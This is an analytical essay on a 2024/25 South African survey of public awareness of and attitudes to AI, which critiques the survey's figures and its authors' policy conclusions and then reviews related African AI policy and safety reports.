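The HSRC has run the South African Social Attitudes Survey every year since 2003. For the 2024/25 round, the Global Center on AI Governance (GCG) designed a module of questions on AI. GCG reports that the results are based on 3,095 interviews with people aged 16 and over. Fieldworkers interviewed people in towns and rural areas across all nine provinces, in the official language each person preferred. They asked how people had learned about AI, how they felt about its effects and how much they trusted the institutions that use it. Some questions had a fixed set of answers, and others let people reply in their own words. AI was only one of the survey's subjects, so the fieldworkers had little room to follow up on puzzling answers.

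The HSRC chose its sample to represent the whole country. The main result is that 37% of respondents had never heard of AI. The margin of error, calculated from that share and the 3,095 interviews, is about 1.7 percentage points either way at the 95% confidence level (1.96 × √(0.37 × 0.63 ÷ 3,095)).

The formula assumes that the HSRC picked each person independently. National surveys usually pick small areas and interview several people in each, which widens the margin because neighbours tend to resemble one another. If this clustering doubled the variance, the margin would be about 2.4 points. The result would still be somewhere between 34% and 40%, and no plausible sampling error would be large enough to suggest that ignorance of AI is rare in South Africa.

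### What people knew, hoped and feared

Junck and Adams presented the main findings to a general audience in an interview with The Conversation, *One in three South Africans have never heard of AI* (2025). Among respondents, 37% had never heard of AI, and another 36% had heard of it but knew very little about it or about the part it might already play in their lives. Junck and Adams say the term barely registers for this combined 73%.

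The 73% total combines two different groups. People who have heard of AI but say they know little about it may just be modest, and many people who use AI every day would give the same answer. In the foreword to the annual report, Adams puts the share with a very limited grasp of the term at around two thirds. Sampling error would not explain a gap that large, so the two published percentages are safer to quote than their total.

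Most people got their information about AI from social media. Only 4% had learned about it through formal education and 2% through their workplace or professional training.

Nearly 47% of respondents thought AI's effect on society was largely positive, 40% had no clear leaning, and the remaining 13% or so included those who thought the effect was bad. Respondents worried that machines would replace them or make their skills worth less, and that criminals would use AI to scam them. Over the next ten years, they hoped AI would improve health and create jobs.

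Trust depended on the task. People hoped that large technology companies would bring connectivity and jobs, and they trusted the government most when it used AI in areas such as health and education. But they also objected to AI carrying out care tasks unsupervised, and they wanted schooling to keep learning from human experience. They got most of their information about AI from social media, but worried about data privacy and harmful content reaching children there, and wanted human oversight.

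GCG says the report focuses particularly on "gendered impacts and experiences", but neither its summary nor the interview in The Conversation gives separate figures for men and women. The national percentages don't show how much, if at all, men and women differ.

### From low awareness to policy

Junck and Adams argue that a lack of basic knowledge prevents meaningful public debate about AI and leaves people open to hype, misinformation and exploitation. They conclude that South Africa needs AI literacy, which roughly means enough understanding to recognise AI and question how others use it. The survey is good evidence that basic knowledge is lacking, but the rest of the argument needs other kinds of evidence.

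People can be affected by AI, or use it, without knowing the term. Junck and Adams mention credit scoring, healthcare and social media moderation, where people often can't see that AI is being used. A woman might read news in a feed sorted by AI, apply for a loan scored by an automated system, and truthfully tell a fieldworker that she has never heard of AI. She may still have firm views on whether a lender should have to explain a refusal. Someone who knows a chatbot by its brand name may also not recognise a translated phrase for "artificial intelligence".

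*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 47 countries in which 66% of people used AI intentionally and regularly, yet about half felt they did not understand it or know when and how it was in use.

South African figures on AI use differ sharply from the HSRC's figures on awareness. Creamer Media's *South African online population expresses optimism about AI* reports an Ipsos and Google survey in which 55% of respondents had used generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) in the past year, up from 45% in 2023. As the headline indicates, the respondents had internet access, although the article's text refers simply to "South Africans". The HSRC sample also includes people who are rarely or never online. Both results can be right, and together they suggest that many South Africans already use AI while many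 others have not heard of it. The ten-point rise also suggests that awareness may have grown since the HSRC's fieldwork.

The percentages on social impact are harder to interpret than those on awareness, because Junck and Adams do not say in the interview whether fieldworkers asked everyone about it or only the 63% who had heard of AI. At most 27% of the sample knew more than very little about AI. If everyone was asked, at least 20 of the 47 percentage points for positive answers came from people who had never heard of AI or knew very little about it. If only those who had heard of AI were asked, the positive answers amount to about 30% of the whole sample, and better-informed people could account for nearly all of them. For the same reason, the 4% who learned about AI through formal education could be about 124 people, if that is a share of the full sample, or 78, if it is a share of those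 who had heard of AI.

People who form an opinion during an interview tend to rely on the wording of the question. Engineering News' *More than three-quarters of people in South Africa say AI is useful* covers a similar-sounding question, but a person can find a tool useful and still think it bad for society. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of American and British polls by the research organisation GovAI, found that general attitudes vary between surveys and that many respondents express positive and negative feelings at once. Opinions are unlikely to be firmer in South Africa, where over a third of people do not know the term.

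Roberts, Bohler and colleagues (2019) used an earlier round of the HSRC survey in *Rise of the robots* and found South Africans generally positive about technological advances but deeply concerned about losing jobs. About five years later, Junck and her co-authors, who included Roberts, found much the same mixture of attitudes to AI. This similarity gives some reason to trust the broad finding, but it may also mean that many respondents were giving their view of technology and unemployment in general rather than AI in particular.

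The HSRC could test this in a later round by reading half the sample a short description of AI before asking for an opinion. It could also ask about particular uses, such as a computer program that decides who gets credit, without mentioning AI. The replies about care, schooling and children are already closer to answers about particular uses, since people know those subjects well. If some of those replies came from people who knew little about AI, they also count against the claim that lack of knowledge prevents meaningful debate.

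A narrower version of the argument is more convincing. South African law restricts some decisions based solely on automated profiling, but a person can hardly use that protection if she does not know that software made the decision. Teaching the public about AI would help her a little, but requiring lenders to disclose such decisions would help more, because it would work even if she had never taken a course. Junck and Adams concentrate on education, although they also want civil society organisations and researchers to track harms and speak out when those who use AI avoid accountability.

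### The advice on AI literacy

Junck and Adams want AI literacy to start from people's daily concerns and shared language. They mention the Indian Institute of Technology's free online AI course for teachers, who can pass on what they learn to their students, as one model. A local example is *The Final Spring*, a play about a robot that came out of a partnership between the University of the Western Cape, a high school and a theatre company. Junck and Adams think stories can make complicated technology easier to relate to, and they want companies to build AI with local communities. They also want reliable information to reach older people and others who feel left out, not only schoolchildren.

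They offer no evidence that either project raised anyone's understanding. A play may affect an audience deeply but reach only a few hundred people at a time. Training teachers could reach far more people, but only those in school, which is why the remark about older people matters. The government could use the survey as a baseline for measuring such efforts if the HSRC asks the same questions again.

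GCG also hopes to repeat the study in other African countries. In the annual report for the year to February 2026, Adams writes that this should happen in the coming year, but she names no countries. Adeleke's list of plans in the same report does not include the surveys.

### A national policy without a public draft

When Junck and Adams gave their interview in September 2025, the government had published a policy framework on AI and was working towards a national strategy. Cabinet later approved a draft national AI policy, which the government published on 10 April 2026 for two months of public comment. On 26 April Solly Malatsi, the minister of communications and digital technologies, withdrew the draft because its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June so that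 officials could rework the text.

The new version may have a different structure. In July, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *Radical rethink for South Africa's national AI policy* that the government would issue guidelines and leave individual sectors to write their own AI strategies. In October, van Rooyen (2026) reported in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* that the redraft should go to Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that. Whitehead (2026) reported in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* that in late November the officials redrafting the policy told Parliament's communications committee they had no mandate to brief its members. Members of Parliament were meanwhile considering a separate AI Act. In early December 2026, South Africa therefore had neither a national AI policy nor a draft that the public could read.

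The survey gives the government a reason to plan the next consultation differently. Inviting written comments on an AI policy is of little use to people who have never heard of AI. If sectors do write their own strategies, health and education departments could ask patients and parents about specific uses of AI, which they could discuss without knowing the vocabulary. GCG could press for this, since it works with the government on the national AI strategy and plans to hold events with Google on the policy's priorities. No one outside government can yet tell whether the survey has influenced the redraft.

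### Technology policy in five countries

Junck had co-written a report that included South African policy before the draft appeared. *Emerging technology policies and democracy in Africa* (Alayande, Segun and Junck, 2025) compares South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and Zambia. It covers laws and strategies on internet connectivity, digital public infrastructure and AI, starting from each country's rules on data protection and cybersecurity. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published the report in March 2025 with support from the Danish embassy in Washington.

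They found governments optimistic about what technology would do for their economies and quick to publish drafts or call meetings. They rated the policies of every country except Zambia as comparatively robust. But governments often lacked the capacity to carry out their policies, which were fragmented and sometimes overlapped. Women, rural communities and poorer urban areas were falling behind. They recommend simpler legal frameworks with stronger institutions to enforce them, better training for policymakers and more public awareness of digital rights.

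The report is inconsistent about Zambia. Its summary says the country lacks dedicated policies on emerging technologies, but a later passage notes that Zambia had recently launched an AI strategy. The report also counts regular public consultation as a strength in all five countries. Given the survey's findings, that judgement looks generous for South Africa, where an open consultation on AI can still reach few people.

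### An African agenda for AI safety

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a white paper on how to prevent harm from AI systems, also includes public literacy among its proposals. It argues that Africa faces its own mix of risks and has had little influence on international discussions about them. Segun led the work, and Junck is sixth of 25 authors. The order of names doesn't show which parts she wrote, so the paper's positions can only be attributed to the group. Another author, Matthew Smith, works at Canada's International Development Research Centre, which funds GCG's main projects.

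The authors sort risks into malicious use, malfunction and wider effects on society, following the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025. They are concerned about:

- faked recordings and automated accounts that interfere with elections
- police use of facial recognition against opponents of the government
- dependence on foreign companies for data centres and models
- job losses, scarce computing power and the environmental costs of AI

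This idea of safety is broader than the technical one, which concentrates on making systems behave as their developers intend. The authors fear that if powerful countries focus only on technical safety, they will neglect social and economic harm, to which African countries are more exposed.

Some of the evidence the authors cite is not really about AI, such as conspiracy theories during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo and the Nigerian government's demand for the power to delete posts on Twitter. These cases show how much damage misinformation or censorship can do, but not how much AI adds to it. A more direct but fairly modest example is from Ghana, where OpenAI banned the accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used ChatGPT to write comments on its own posts about the presidential election.

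The paper is on firmer ground when it describes what governments have not done. Only 26.8% of the African states with available measurements showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and none had an AI safety institute. The authors propose a five-part plan:

1. Base policy on the human rights of the people most vulnerable to harm from AI.
2. Set up an African AI Safety Institute.
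3. Promote public literacy and awareness.
4. Build an early warning system, with tests of AI models in more than 25 African languages.
5. Hold a yearly forum on AI safety and security at the African Union.

The language tests are the most specific of these proposals, and developers could start on them without waiting for a new institute. The survey supports the call for public awareness in South Africa, but it has no bearing on whether a continental institute would work.

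### Generative AI in 50 projects

The Gates Foundation study is about people who were already trying to use AI. In 2023 the foundation awarded more than US$7.5 million to 50 projects in Africa, Asia and South America that tested generative AI on social and economic problems. GCG led a network of experts who advised the projects on ethics and gender and gathered evidence from them on whether the tools were useful and safe, and what prevented people from using them safely and fairly.

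The work led to a review article by almost 70 people, *Mapping the potential and limitations of using generative AI technologies*, published in *Nature Computational Science* in February 2026. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues conclude that generative AI could considerably speed up progress on some of the United Nations' development goals, but that building tools suited to local conditions faces considerable obstacles. They want the experience of local projects to inform safeguards for people's rights. Junck is listed third, which suggests she contributed more to this article than to the safety paper, though its conclusions are again not hers alone.

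The article draws on the experience of researchers who were using the technology in their own projects, and the same foundation funded both the projects and the article. People who have built a tool have reasons to think it promising, so these researchers' account of what went wrong is probably more reliable than their estimate of how much good such tools could do.
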